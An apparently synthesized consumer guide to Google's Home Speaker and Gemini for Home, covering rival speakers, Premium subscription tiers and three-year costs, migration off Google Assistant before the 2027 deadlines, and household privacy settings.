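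For now, the HomePod mini 2 comes with the older Siri. When Siri AI arrives, the owner of the home will need a recent Apple device, such as an iPhone 15 Pro or later, to activate it. MacRumors reports that it will start in English only, in eight countries.

Apple's HomePod mini 2 includes some hardware that Google's speaker doesn't. It can measure temperature and humidity and use the readings to start automations, such as turning on a fan. It can also listen for a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm and send an alert to the owner's phone. Its cable, like Google's, is permanently attached.

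For most households, how reliably the assistant controls the home will matter more than a tweeter, but these hardware differences don't show which assistant is more reliable.

### Pairing two speakers with a Google TV Streamer

Android Central's reviewer was pleased that two Google Home Speakers can work with a Google TV Streamer. Amazon already offered a similar pairing between its Echo speakers and Fire TV devices.

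The two speakers cost $200, not including the Streamer. A pair should fix one fault RTINGS found, because each speaker can play its own channel, and it will be louder than a single speaker. The second speaker won't add the deep bass of an explosion, because it has the same small driver as the first. RTINGS also found a noticeable delay when playing sound from phones, enough to put voices out of sync with lips in some apps. The Streamer may handle the timing better, but anyone buying a pair for this purpose should watch some dialogue while they can still return the speakers.

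Apple and Amazon offer similar arrangements. Apple lets users combine up to four HomePod mini 2 speakers with the latest Apple TV 4K, and four speakers would cost $596. Amazon planned to let the Echo Dot Max join a home theater built around certain Fire TV devices, but the feature wasn't yet available when Expert Reviews tested the speaker for its *Amazon Echo Dot Max (2025) review*.

For someone who just wants better TV sound, a soundbar is the more obvious purchase. A pair of Google Home Speakers makes most sense if the buyer wants two smart speakers in the living room anyway.

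### Who gains from the new hardware

A first-time buyer gets a competent small speaker with current radios for $99.99. The Echo Dot Max costs about the same and sounds about as good, so the choice should depend on what else is in the house. Google cameras or a Google TV Streamer are a reason to choose Google's speaker, while a Ring doorbell or Zigbee bulbs are a reason to choose Amazon's. The HomePod mini 2 is an option only for people with an iPhone or iPad, and it costs $50 more even though its main new feature is missing.

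Nest Mini owners will hear the biggest difference. The upgrade is worth considering for a kitchen or bedroom where people play music most days, but better sound isn't worth $100 in a room where the speaker mostly sets timers.

Nest Audio owners have little reason to switch, since they would pay the same price again for a speaker with less treble and slightly less volume. Android Central's reviewer advised them to keep what they have unless they are having trouble with Gemini. Even then, a new speaker might not help. Engadget warned that people who are unhappy with Google's app and assistant will find the same software on the Home Speaker. Its better microphones are a fair reason to replace a Nest Audio that often mishears people in a noisy room.

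That advice may change if the household has Thread devices but no suitable border router. Engadget considered the speaker a worthwhile upgrade from the Nest Audio for homes that can use Thread. One new speaker will often be enough for the whole home, though, so the Nest Audio can keep playing music in the living room.

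## Choosing between the free assistant and Google Home Premium

The speaker's $99.99 price includes Gemini for Home, which handles ordinary requests without a monthly fee. Google Home Premium adds paid features in two plans, Standard and Advanced. Either plan covers every Google speaker, display and camera in the home for a single fee.

### What each plan includes

Google charges $10 a month or $100 a year for Standard, and $20 a month or $200 a year for Advanced. The camera rows in the table apply to Google's newest wired cameras.

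| | Free | Standard | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, timers, lists, answers and device control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continued Conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Live | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automations from a written description | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts when the speaker hears a smoke alarm or breaking glass | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency calling from the app (US only) | No | Yes | Yes |
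| Live camera view and alerts for people, animals and vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts that recognize familiar faces | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recordings of camera events | 10-second clips, kept 6 hours | Kept 30 days | Kept 60 days |
| Continuous recording | No | No | Kept 10 days |
| Written descriptions of camera events | No | No | Yes |
| Questions about live or recorded video | No | No | Yes |
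| Home Brief | No | No | Yes |

The $10-a-month Google Home Premium plan includes Gemini Live but not camera search or Home Briefs. Google's release notes for June 2, 2026 list the Advanced plan as a requirement for Home Briefs and for searching live video by voice, and its help page for the assistant lists the same requirement for searching recorded video. In Google's launch post, Chen and Alexander listed all three features under Google Home Premium without naming a plan, so a reader could easily think the $10 plan includes them all.

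Everything that Advanced adds to Standard involves a camera. A household without one would pay the extra $10 a month for nothing.

Standard has some uses without a camera. Subscribers get Gemini Live and an alert if the speaker hears a smoke alarm or breaking glass while they are out. The alerts could matter more than Gemini Live to someone who travels a lot, although Apple's HomePod mini 2 listens for smoke alarms without a subscription.

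### How Gemini Live works

A user starts Gemini Live by saying "Hey Google, let's chat". Until the session ends, they can ask more questions, change the subject or interrupt a reply. Google suggests using it to rehearse lines for a play, practice a language or work through a household repair one step at a time.

The free Continued Conversation setting is enough for a quick follow-up question. Gemini Live is more useful to someone who wants to talk for ten minutes and interrupt when the assistant goes off track.

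Gemini Live doesn't require the Google Home Speaker. Google now includes the first-generation Nest Hub and Google Home Mini among the older devices that can run it. The original Google Home, the Google Home Max and other companies' speakers can't.

Google announced an improved version of Gemini Live on November 17, 2026, in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026). mobiFlip's *Google kündigt schnelleres Gemini Live für Smart Home an* (2026) reports that Google promised a much faster underlying design but gave no date beyond "soon". Google began the rollout on about November 25 and expected it to take several weeks, according to release notes reproduced in *Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* (Kellen, 2026).

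*Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers with the new version can set timers, add reminders and control devices without ending the chat. For example, someone talking through a recipe can start a timer for the pasta and go on discussing the sauce. Previously, the subscription mode was worse at everyday tasks than the free assistant. Some subscribers may still have the old version in early December, and they can check by asking for a timer during a chat.

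### How the camera features work

Nest cameras save a clip when they detect activity. With the Advanced plan, Gemini also describes what happened, which makes the alerts more detailed.

Users can then ask the speaker questions about past events, such as "Were any packages delivered?" or "When did the dog go outside?" The speaker answers with a spoken summary. A smart display can also show the clips, but owners of the Google Home Speaker have to open the app to see them.

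Google requires users to turn on event descriptions before they can search by voice. This suggests that Gemini relies at least partly on the written descriptions instead of reanalyzing weeks of video for each question. If so, it could miss a detail that the description left out. It also can't find anything the camera didn't record, so "no packages today" may only mean that the camera missed the delivery.

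Searches can use facts the household has saved in Ask Home, the part of the Google Home app where people type questions. If a parent has saved that the nanny's name is Alice and asks when the nanny came home, Gemini may look for the face labeled Alice. This depends on familiar-face detection, which Google doesn't offer for cameras in Illinois.

In November 2026, Google extended the descriptions to sounds from outside the camera's view, including barking, sirens, footsteps and breaking glass. *Google Home Rolls Out Huge Fall 2026 Update* (Kellen, 2026) reports that subscribers can search for those sounds in Ask Home.

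Live search lets Gemini answer questions about the present. When a user asks "Are the garbage cans out front?", Gemini checks the doorbell camera's current view. This works only if a camera is pointing at the right place. Until June 2, 2026, Google offered live search and Home Briefs by voice in the United States only. It then extended them to every country and language the assistant supports.

A Home Brief summarizes the day's most notable camera events and is available each evening. Users can also request one for a particular period or topic, and they can ask Gemini to include things it might otherwise leave out, such as birds in the garden. Because Gemini selects the events, a Brief is convenient for catching up but can't be relied on to confirm that nothing happened.

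Owners of older cameras should check compatibility before they pay for Advanced, because Google's pages conflict. The plan page lists event descriptions, video search and daily summaries for Google's battery-powered cameras and doorbell, but the support page on Premium features limits them to the newest wired models: the third-generation indoor camera, the second-generation outdoor camera and the third-generation doorbell. Google also says on the support page that some AI features will reach more devices over time, so that page may be out of date. An owner can look for the event descriptions setting in the Google Home app, or pay for one month before committing to a year.

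### Creating automations from a description

An automation is a rule that makes devices act by themselves, such as one that turns on the porch light at sunset. Google's Help me create feature, which comes with Standard, builds one from a plain description. In one of Google's examples, the user asks for the lights to make an empty house look occupied at night. Gemini has to turn that request into a time, a condition and a set of actions for particular lights.

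Google describes this feature as one people use by typing in the app, so they shouldn't subscribe expecting to dictate automations to the speaker. The feature needs devices to control but doesn't need a camera.

Descriptions of automations can be vague. Google's leaflet for professional installers, *Deliver an upgraded smart home experience with Gemini* (2025), suggests "Make the home safer at night", which Gemini would carry out by locking the doors and adjusting the lights. A family might not want the back door to lock while someone is in the garden, so they should check each new automation before relying on it, especially since automations were Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest area in the *SMH-Bench* tests.

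Since May 2026, cameras with Gemini have also been able to start automations when they detect an event the user has described, such as a raccoon near the trash bin or a car door left open. Google recommends describing only things the camera can see clearly. It didn't specify in its May release notes which plan these triggers require, so it's worth checking in the app before buying Premium mainly for this feature.

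### What three years cost

These totals include one speaker at full price and leave out tax. They assume Google doesn't change its subscription prices for three years.

| Choice | Subscription payments | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Free assistant | None | $99.99 |
| Advanced for one month each year | 3 × $20 | $159.99 |
| Standard, paid yearly | 3 × $100 | $399.99 |
| Standard, six-month trial, then monthly | 30 × $10 | $399.99 |
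| Standard, paid monthly without a trial | 36 × $10 | $459.99 |
| Advanced, paid yearly | 3 × $200 | $699.99 |
| Advanced, paid monthly | 36 × $20 | $819.99 |

Over three years, Standard costs three times as much as the speaker, and Advanced six times as much. A sale on the speaker makes little difference by comparison. The discount in Kellen (2026), *Here's 20% Off the New Google Home Speaker*, is worth $20, or two months of Standard. A household that needs a new camera for the Advanced features also has to pay for the camera.

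A yearly subscription costs the same as ten monthly payments, so it saves money only for people who keep the plan for more than ten months. Someone who wants camera summaries for a summer vacation can pay $20 for one month of Advanced, save any important clips, and then cancel. Continuous recording starts only after the subscription does, so subscribing after a burglary won't provide earlier footage.

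Someone who got the six-month trial can pay less than the total in the table. Six monthly payments followed by two yearly ones would cover the remaining 30 months for $260, making the three-year total $359.99. To switch from monthly to yearly billing, the subscriber has to turn off automatic renewal, wait for the paid month to end and then subscribe again.

### Whether the trial is still available

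The six-month offer, which was limited to new subscribers and one trial per home, ended in the United States on September 30, 2026 (Google, 2026). The free period starts the day the buyer activates the speaker, so some households will still have it in early 2027.

In Japan, Google's store introduced a 30-day trial of Standard in mid-October, after its six-month offer ended (石井, 2026, *6分の1。Google ストア「Google Home スピーカー」新購入特典提供*). Best Buy also advertises a 30-day trial in Canada, and that offer ends at the same time as the Japanese one, 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on December 31, 2028. Google therefore probably has one policy for many countries, including the United States, but American buyers should confirm this before they order.

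A 30-day trial saves a monthly subscriber only $10, which brings the three-year total on Standard to $449.99. The trial is still a good way to find out whether anyone in the house uses Gemini Live after the first week. It can't be used to test camera search or Home Briefs, because those need Advanced.

The sources conflict about what happens when a trial ends. Under Google's terms for the six-month offer, the subscription expires unless the user renews it with a valid payment method, and the Japanese terms for the shorter trial are similar. But Mouse Print, a consumer-advice site, warned that Google had built a 30-day trial into Gemini's setup and would charge people $10 a month or $100 if they didn't cancel. Its screenshot showed an "acknowledge" button and no way to decline. These may be different offers. Google says it notifies users in the app and by email about the end of a trial, but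 it is safer to check the end date on the Google Store's subscriptions page right after setup.

When Premium ends, the speaker keeps working. Chrome Unboxed, a technology site, explains that the paid features turn off and the household goes back to the basic version of Gemini for Home.

### Google AI plans that include Premium

Some people already have Google Home Premium without realizing it. Google AI Pro, a subscription to the company's more capable AI tools, includes the Standard plan, and AI Ultra includes Advanced. When Premium launched in 2025, 9to5Google listed AI Pro at $19.99 a month and AI Ultra at $249.99. AI Pro subscribers could add Advanced for another $10 a month.

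AI Pro is poor value for someone who only wants Gemini Live on a speaker, since Standard alone costs half as much. It makes more sense for someone who would use the rest of the package. One Android Authority writer had been paying separately for the Google One Premium storage plan and Nest Aware, Google's older camera subscription. AI Pro replaced both for the same total price.

A Black Friday offer also priced AI Pro at $100 a year, the same as Standard. *Google Gemini AI Pro for just $100 a year* (Lynch, 2026) described the offer as exclusive to existing subscribers. Anyone who can still get it should compare the two plans before paying for Standard. AI Pro subscribers may need to activate the Home Premium benefit from their account, and they should cancel any separate Standard subscription to avoid paying twice.

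### The dispute over the paywall

Several reviewers objected to the subscription as soon as Google opened pre-orders. Davies (2026) complained in *The new Google Home Speaker will finally replace the Next Audio* that most of the clever Gemini tools were behind the paywall. Bray (2026) warned in *The new Google Home Speaker wants to be your friend* that buyers would have to pay to make the most of the speaker. Diaz (2026) renewed the complaint over the November upgrade, noting in *Gemini Live is Google Home's next upgrade project* that only subscribers would benefit.

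Davies is right about the features that Google Assistant had no real equivalent for, such as long conversations with interruptions or spoken answers about what a camera saw. But "most" is too strong if you count the assistant's better understanding of speech. Combined commands, mid-sentence corrections and multi-step questions are all free, and a typical household will probably use them far more often than Gemini Live.

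That is also the best argument for how Google divides the features. Under its 2025 terms, Amazon charged customers without Prime for Alexa+ itself, whereas Google charges only for the extras. Google advertises the free assistant prominently, but Chen and Alexander don't use it to justify the fee.

Google already charged for camera features through Nest Aware, which Premium replaced. It moved existing customers to the corresponding new plan without changing their bills, so they got Gemini Live, the conversation mode, at no extra charge. Google points this out to reassure subscribers, but it is a weaker defense of the fee for people without cameras, who have to pay for 30 days of video history they can't use to get Gemini Live.

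Running costs are another possible justification for the subscription, although Google doesn't offer it in the launch post or on the plan page. Every conversation uses computing power on Google's servers. A half-hour chat should use much more than a request to turn on a lamp, and describing camera footage adds work even on days when nobody asks a question. A one-time payment of $99.99 is an awkward way to fund that for years. But without figures from Google, outsiders can't tell whether $10 a month is close to the cost or far above it. The free assistant also uses Google's servers, so costs alone don't explain why the company put the paywall where it did.

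### Which plan suits which household

A household without cameras should start with the free assistant. If someone regularly wants long spoken conversations, or if the smoke-alarm and glass-breaking alerts would be useful, Standard is worth trying for a month. Advanced is not worth buying without cameras.

Camera owners who only check the live view can stay on the free plan. Those who want to look back at last week's visitors need Standard, which keeps clips for 30 days. Advanced is for people who want continuous recording or would often ask questions about the footage. They should check that their cameras support those features before paying for a year.

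Google AI Pro subscribers can activate the included Standard plan and need Advanced only if they want the camera features. A family that wants summaries only while traveling can use the free assistant most of the year and buy Advanced for the month they are away.

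## Setting up the speaker and moving a home off Google Assistant

Setting up the Google Home Speaker is straightforward in a home with no other Google speakers, because there is nothing to replace. In a home that already uses Google Assistant, one of the steps permanently changes everybody else's speakers too, so it's worth doing a few checks first.

### The switch that nobody can reverse

Opting in to Gemini for Home permanently switches every compatible speaker and display in the home, including speakers the household buys later. Google says a device that isn't compatible yet will switch automatically if it becomes compatible. One person with the app can make this decision for a whole family, so they should ask the others first, particularly anyone who relies on spoken commands because phones or light switches are hard for them to use.

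Adding the speaker makes a home eligible for Gemini, but the household still has to opt in, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*. Google doesn't explain there what the speaker does in a home that declines. Since Google designed it for Gemini, a buyer should assume that using it properly means switching the whole home. Returning the speaker after the switch won't bring Google Assistant back to the home's other speakers.

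The switch applies to one home in the app, not a user's whole account. Google's answers to users' questions explain that someone who manages their own flat and a parent's house can switch only the flat. A user might therefore be able to try the new assistant first by registering the new speaker as a separate home and keeping the older speakers in the existing one. Google doesn't describe this as an option, and the speaker probably couldn't control lights that belong to the first home, but it might be enough for a week of timers, music and questions.

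### Check the country, language and accounts

The voice assistant is available in Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It speaks Danish, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Norwegian, Spanish and Swedish. It doesn't support Finnish, so a household in Finland has to use another language, such as English. Google asks users to check that the home's address in the app is correct.

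The next thing to check is which Google accounts the home uses. On May 27, 2026, Google said it didn't yet support Workspace accounts or Family Link child accounts, and that a home with either couldn't opt in. Workspace is Google's service for companies and schools, though some families use it for email addresses at their own domain. Family Link lets parents supervise a child's account.

Children can now use the assistant in all supported countries and languages, according to Google's release notes from the week the speaker went on sale, which Droid Life reproduced. The May exclusion is puzzling, because Google had already allowed supervised accounts that spring, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Adds Spanish Support and Launches in Mexico*. Perhaps the first rollout to children covered only some countries.

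The limit on Workspace accounts was still in place in August 2026, and a household should assume it still applies. Li reported in *Google Home expands Workspace support, including Nest migration & sharing* that Google had relaxed other restrictions in the spring, letting Workspace users invite people to their homes and move Nest accounts over. Google still recommended a personal account for the main home, partly because an employer can take back a work account and lock the user out of their devices.

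A Workspace user can now invite a personal account to the home. This may not be enough to allow the switch, because Google's wording in May suggests that even one Workspace account could block it. If the Workspace account has to be removed, that should wait until the personal account has full control of the devices.

### List the older speakers and displays

Every speaker and display Google has released since 2016 can run the new assistant, but some support fewer of its features. Other companies' products were receiving the update inconsistently in early December, according to *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush's (2026) account for Android Authority.

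| Device | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Google Home Speaker, Nest Audio, Nest Mini (2nd generation), Google Home Mini, Nest Hub (both generations), Nest Hub Max | The full assistant, including Gemini Live for subscribers |
| Google Home (2016), Google Home Max, Nest Wifi point | Most features, but not Gemini Live |
| Other companies' speakers | Most features, but not Gemini Live, once the update arrives |
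| Sonos speakers, and Lenovo and JBL displays still waiting for the update | No Gemini yet |

The Nest Wifi point is a Wi-Fi extender with a built-in speaker. Guides from before late July may wrongly list the Google Home Mini and the first-generation Nest Hub as lacking Gemini Live. Google still listed both without it in June, and *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live* (Morgan, 2026) reported the change on July 27.

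Google's older devices also need recent firmware, the software that runs inside them. Speakers need at least Cast firmware 3.76, and displays need at least Fuchsia firmware 28. A speaker that has been in storage may need to be plugged in and online for a while before it's ready.

### Add the speaker and opt in

The speaker has to be plugged in and within range of the home's Wi-Fi. The phone needs version 4.1 or later of the Google Home app, and Google tells Android users to also update a component called Speech Recognition and Synthesis. Since May 2026, device setup in the app has begun with a QR code scanner. Before that, people had to choose from a menu, which required knowing whether they had a Matter device, a Nest device or something else.

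Once the home is eligible, the app sends a notification titled "Introducing Gemini for Home". Tapping it and then "Get started" begins the switch. Anyone who dismissed the notification can tap their profile picture, open Home settings and look for a banner about setting up Gemini for Home. A household that wants Gemini on its older speakers without buying the new one may have to request early access from the same menu.

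The prompts introduce the new features and ask the user to acknowledge some disclosures. Anyone who is still undecided should stop there.

The simplest way to check that the switch worked is to ask the speaker, "Who are you?" The list of voices in the app is another clue, because Google named Assistant's voices after colors, such as Red, and Gemini's after plants, such as Pothos.

### Choose a voice and a response filter

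Gemini uses the same voice throughout a home, chosen under "Voice selection" in the assistant's settings. The same menu has a sensitivity control for "Hey Google", which may help if the speaker responds to the television or often misses the phrase.

The response filter limits answers on sensitive topics. By default it applies to guests, but the household can extend it to everyone or turn it off. Children enrolled in Voice Match, which lets the speaker recognize who is talking, always get filtered answers. A child who isn't enrolled presumably counts as a guest, so turning the filter off could expose that child to unfiltered answers.

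Parents also need to set up parental controls early, because Google warns that children in the home will have access to Gemini after the upgrade.

The filter can affect adults too. In May, Google changed its safeguards to make it easier for adults to get answers such as a margarita recipe. If the assistant still refuses ordinary requests from adults, Google suggests checking the response filter and the parental controls.

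### Relink services and test the routines

Google says Gemini for Home works with the same outside services as Google Assistant, so most music accounts and smart bulbs should carry over. The assistant's settings list the services it uses for calendars, calls, home control, media, notes, photos and tasks. The notes and tasks settings are easy to overlook, and a shopping list can end up in the wrong app as a result.

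Testing one device from each manufacturer will show whether the connections still work. If the link to a manufacturer's account has expired, all of that company's devices may appear offline. Since April 2026, the Google Home app has shown a prompt to relink the account when this is the cause. A lamp that also fails in its manufacturer's app has a different problem, usually with its power or Wi-Fi.

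Routines need more care. A routine is a saved set of actions that starts with a phrase or at a set time. For example, saying "I'm home" could turn on the hall lights and the heating. Google said in April that it had made routines more consistent and stopped other smart-home commands from interfering with them. But one Android Authority reader complained in November that Gemini couldn't run routines at all, and another had set up automations to replace spoken commands that used to work.

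The safest approach is to write down each routine, including the exact phrase that starts it, and run it once with Google Assistant before the switch. If a routine fails under Gemini a day later, the household will know it wasn't already broken. Routines that lock doors or change the heating should come first.

### When setup goes wrong

Most of these fixes come from Google's help pages and release notes.

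| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No banner for Gemini in Home settings | A Workspace account, an unsupported country or language, an old app, or no request for early access | Check the account, region and language, update the app, then request early access |
| "Unable to save settings" when requesting early access | A Google Groups setting that stops Google from adding the user to the program | In Google Groups, open Global settings and check "Add me to their groups" |
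| Gemini in one home but not in another | Google switches each home separately | Select the other home in the app and look for its invitation |
| One speaker still uses Google Assistant | Old firmware, or another company's device without the update | Check the firmware on a Google device; wait for the update on another company's |
| A lamp or plug appears offline | An expired link to the manufacturer's account | Open the device in the app and follow the prompt to relink |
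| The assistant asks for a linked account | A missing link to the service | Link it in the app and repeat the request |
| The assistant refuses harmless adult questions | The response filter or parental controls | Check both settings |

The Google Groups fault is the least obvious because few people would look for the solution in a mailing-list service. A request to link an account, however, is a sign that the assistant is working properly. Google corrected the assistant in November 2025 so that it tells users when they need to link an account, according to Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions*.

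### The deadlines in 2027

Google announced on November 20, 2026 that it will shut down the Nest app on January 25, 2027 and remove Google Assistant from speakers and displays on August 2, 2027. Many owners of older Nest cameras and thermostats still use the Nest app.

The Nest deadline is more urgent because some people could lose data. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google will shut down the Nest app in January 2027* that ordinary video history should appear in the Google Home app automatically, but clips users saved themselves won't move by default. Users need to download those clips from Nest's website before the app closes. Anyone who still signs in with a Nest account must also move it to a Google account by March 25, 2027, or Google may delete their data.

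Moving a camera to the Google Home app doesn't require the new voice assistant, so a household can meet the January deadline and keep using Google Assistant until August.

The effect on other companies' speakers in August is less clear. Google promised that Gemini would be available on "all devices", but Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, expected problems with some older hardware. Google said it would share more before the deadline. Until it does, owners of old JBL displays, for example, can't be sure their devices will still respond to voice commands in September 2027.

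Many of the first reactions were angry. Walker (2026), in *Poll*, collected comments from Android Authority readers who considered Gemini a downgrade. One said Gemini could take a minute or more to set a reminder, and an Australian reader argued that Google owed customers refunds under consumer law. Walker also pointed to more positive reports on Reddit from people who had chosen to switch.

The website's polls are too small to be conclusive. When Walker asked whether Gemini for Home had improved, 48% of 64 voters said yes and 27% said it was as bad as ever. In a later poll of 29 voters about their plans, roughly eight intended to leave for another platform and six to switch to Gemini. Annoyed people have more reason to vote and comment, so neither the polls nor the complaints show how common these problems are. The complaints do give a household a list of things to test, starting with routines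 and reminders.

### What happened in one home

When Grush switched his household, he had several older smart-home devices from Google and other companies. Most of the devices he controls by voice kept working, including generic ones, but one cheap smart plug stopped working altogether. He doesn't say whether he tried to relink it or add it again, so the problem may have been fixable.

The speakers and displays caused more trouble. His Lenovo Smart Display had not received Gemini, though some other owners' had. His JBL Link View also stayed on Google Assistant, so he had two assistants in one house. Assistant could still control the home, but it failed to understand searches and other general requests more often than before.

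His experience with Google's own hardware was better. He called the early months "rocky" but found that even old speakers improved dramatically after the late-November updates. He advises people who have only Google speakers to switch now, and owners of other brands to be more cautious. He thinks Sonos owners should wait for official support, because the switch can break the features and commands that Sonos built around Google Assistant.

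The account covers only one person's home, and he didn't count errors before and after. Still, it is useful because the home has a mix of old and new products, as many families' homes do. It also shows that a "compatible" device may not get Gemini on the day the home switches.

### Switching now or waiting

A household with only Google speakers, bulbs from a few well-known brands and simple routines has little reason to delay switching. Switching now leaves eight months to replace a plug or rebuild a routine before Google Assistant ends. A free weekend is a better time than the night before a trip, when the lights need to follow a schedule.

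Waiting makes more sense for people with Sonos speakers or other companies' displays. They gain nothing by switching before their devices are ready, and Google may fix more faults in the meantime. Waiting also makes more sense for a home with dozens of routines or someone who depends on voice control every day. But waiting until late July would be a mistake, because it would leave no time to deal with whatever breaks. Spring 2027 is a reasonable time to look again.

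Anyone thinking of leaving Google should also wait. They can put an Amazon or Apple speaker in one room and compare it with Google Assistant in the others, without changing anything for the rest of the family.

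## Setting privacy controls and limiting security risks

The person who switches a home to Gemini for Home accepts Google's privacy disclosures on behalf of all current and future users and devices there. Google asks that person to discuss this with the rest of the household, including children and guests. The default settings will suit many families, but they keep requests longer than some people would expect, and a few affect what people in the same house can find out about one another.

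### What the microphones pick up

The speaker sends nothing to Google while on standby. But if it mistakes another sound for "Hey Google", or someone accidentally activates it by hand, it sends what people say next as if it were a request. Google uses transcripts of accidental recordings to reduce false activations.

The light ring shows when the assistant is listening, but only to someone who is looking at it. According to Google, owners can also have the speaker play a short sound when it starts and stops listening. The sound is worth turning on for the first week to find out how often the television wakes the speaker. If that happens often, the owner can lower the "Hey Google" sensitivity or move the speaker.

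Continued Conversation and Gemini Live deliberately keep the microphone open after a reply, for about 10 seconds and up to 15 seconds respectively. Saying "stop" or "thank you" ends either one sooner. Even when Gemini correctly ignores background chatter, the software has to process it first.

With Google Assistant, people turned on Continued Conversation only for themselves. Once a home switches to Gemini, one person with administrator rights in the app can turn it on for everyone, on every speaker and display in the home, and the others no longer have that choice.

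The mute switch is on the back of the speaker, near the bottom, and Aly notes that users can't operate it by voice. Google calls it a "hardware mute", which should mean that it physically disconnects the microphones instead of relying on software to ignore them. A muted speaker can still play music from a phone, but it can't hear requests. Premium subscribers presumably also lose detection of smoke alarms and breaking glass while the speaker is muted. Muting makes sense during a private conversation, but a smart speaker is of little use to someone who would keep it muted all day.

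### What Google keeps and who can read it

Google collects a transcript of each request and the assistant's reply. It collects the sound recording only if the user has turned on the setting "Improve Google services with voice, audio and Gemini Live recordings". Google also collects the names of rooms, devices and household members, the status of devices, the home's automations and general location, and anything users have asked the assistant to remember.

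How long the requests last depends on Home History, a log in each user's Google account. These were the rules in late August 2026:

| | Home History on | Home History off |
|---|---|---|
| How long Google saves requests | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion | Up to 24 hours |
| Providing the service, keeping it secure and handling feedback | Yes | Yes |
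| Developing services and training generative AI models | Yes | Not among the uses Google lists |

Google's privacy hub doesn't mention any feature that stops working when Home History is off, so most people probably lose little by turning it off.

Human reviewers, including some who work for Google's contractors, may read and label interactions. Google says it takes steps to remove identifying details, and that reviewers don't get audio recordings or video unless the user separately agrees to share them. But a transcript can still identify someone through its content, such as a reminder about an appointment with a named doctor. Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is harder to follow with a speaker than with a typed chatbot, because the speaker may activate by accident.

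Google says in its privacy hub that it uses household data for the generative models "powering our services", but says in its getting-started guide that it doesn't use personal data to train generative models outside Google Home. Both statements can be true if Google uses household data only for the models behind its home products. However, Google may not count a transcript as "personal data" once it has removed the identifying details, and it doesn't explain on either page whether it can use such transcripts to train its other models.

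Google doesn't use interactions with Gemini for Home to show ads, but it may use the text of Google Assistant requests to personalize ads. Music and video services played on the speaker still follow their own terms.

### Camera footage, faces and saved facts

Cameras raise a different problem, because they record people who never spoke to the assistant or agreed to its terms.

Familiar-face detection is an optional feature that uses images of faces and facial recognition data to tell the owner who is at the door. Google warns that owners in some places may need visitors' consent before scanning their faces, and it makes the owner responsible for following the law. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more* that the feature had expanded beyond Google's own cameras to Walmart's inexpensive Onn cameras.

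Users can also save facts about people and pets. Pet Memory, which Google introduced in June 2026, lets an indoor camera report that "Fido" rather than "a dog" is in the kitchen. Saving a nanny's name is more sensitive than saving a pet's, because together with face recognition it gives the parents a searchable record of when an employee comes and goes. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, a search for a familiar face brings up every event in which the camera detected that face, even if other people were there. The parents should tell the nanny before they set this up.

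In the app, only adult administrators can use Gemini's camera features. But on speakers and displays, household members whose voices the assistant recognizes can search the camera history, and the home's managers can extend this to guests and children. A teenager who comes home late might not expect that a younger brother could ask the speaker about it.

Gemini's descriptions of sounds don't cover speech, but the recording still contains any conversation the camera picked up. An owner who doesn't want conversations recorded can turn off the camera's microphone.

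Since May 2026, users have also been able to share video clips with Google for product improvement and AI training. Sharing is voluntary, but the person who shares a clip decides for everyone who appears in it. Similarly, Google says it shares video with outside apps only with explicit permission, but any member of the home can give that permission for everyone who appears.

Video may remain on Google's servers after an owner deletes it. Google's *Delete video history and snapshots* says that Google keeps no backups and can't recover deleted footage. But in February 2026, Android Authority reported that the FBI had obtained footage from a missing woman's Nest doorbell, after earlier statements that no video was accessible. The FBI said the clip came from "residual data located in backend systems". The case shows that video can exist on Google's servers when the owner can't see any in the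 app, but it doesn't establish how long footage remains there after an owner deletes it.

### Guests, children and other people in the home

When the assistant doesn't recognize a guest's voice, Google doesn't save a Home History for that guest or use their recordings and transcripts to train AI models. It keeps the transcripts temporarily to fix technical problems, but doesn't say for how long.

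An adult who lives in the home but never sets up Voice Match probably counts as a guest too, and so gets more privacy than someone who enrolls. But they can't get personal results from their email or calendar, and the default setting filters their answers.

For children, the advice is the opposite. Google locks Home History off for children too young to consent to data collection and leaves it off by default for older teenagers. Voice Match also keeps the answers children hear filtered. Google advises homes with more than six people to set up Voice Match for supervised children first. It also warns parents that the filters make mistakes, and suggests reminding children that Gemini is not a friend and that they shouldn't tell it personal information.

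People who have access to the home in the app may be able to do the most harm with these features. Google warns that members get broad rights and advises owners to invite only people they trust. When a partner or roommate moves out, removing them from the app is more urgent than clearing the request history, because they may still be able to view the cameras or control devices remotely. The removal can take up to five minutes to take effect.

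### A short procedure

These steps come from *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* and other Google help pages. Most start in the Google Home app, under the profile picture and then "Home settings".

1. Open "Privacy", then "Home History". Choose "Turn off and delete activity", or keep the history and shorten it to three months. Choosing "Turn off" alone leaves the old requests in place. Each adult has to check their own account.
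2. Check that the setting for voice, audio and Gemini Live recordings is off.
3. Open "Gemini for Home voice assistant" and look at Voice Match. Enroll the children, and let each adult choose.
4. In the same menu, open the response filter. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* explains that "Filter responses for guests" covers everyone without Voice Match.
5. Turn off Continued Conversation if nobody uses it.
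6. Restrict searches of the camera history to people with Voice Match.
7. Open the settings of any camera in a private room and turn off Gemini's camera features under "Events" and "Seen events". This also removes the camera from the Home Brief. The menus may have changed, because Schenck reported on November 25 that Premium subscribers would no longer have to configure each camera separately.
8. Save any clips worth keeping, then delete the rest of the video history. This has to be done for one camera at a time.
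9. Under "Home control", check which manufacturers' services the assistant can use, and unlink any it doesn't need.

### Which locks and appliances to connect

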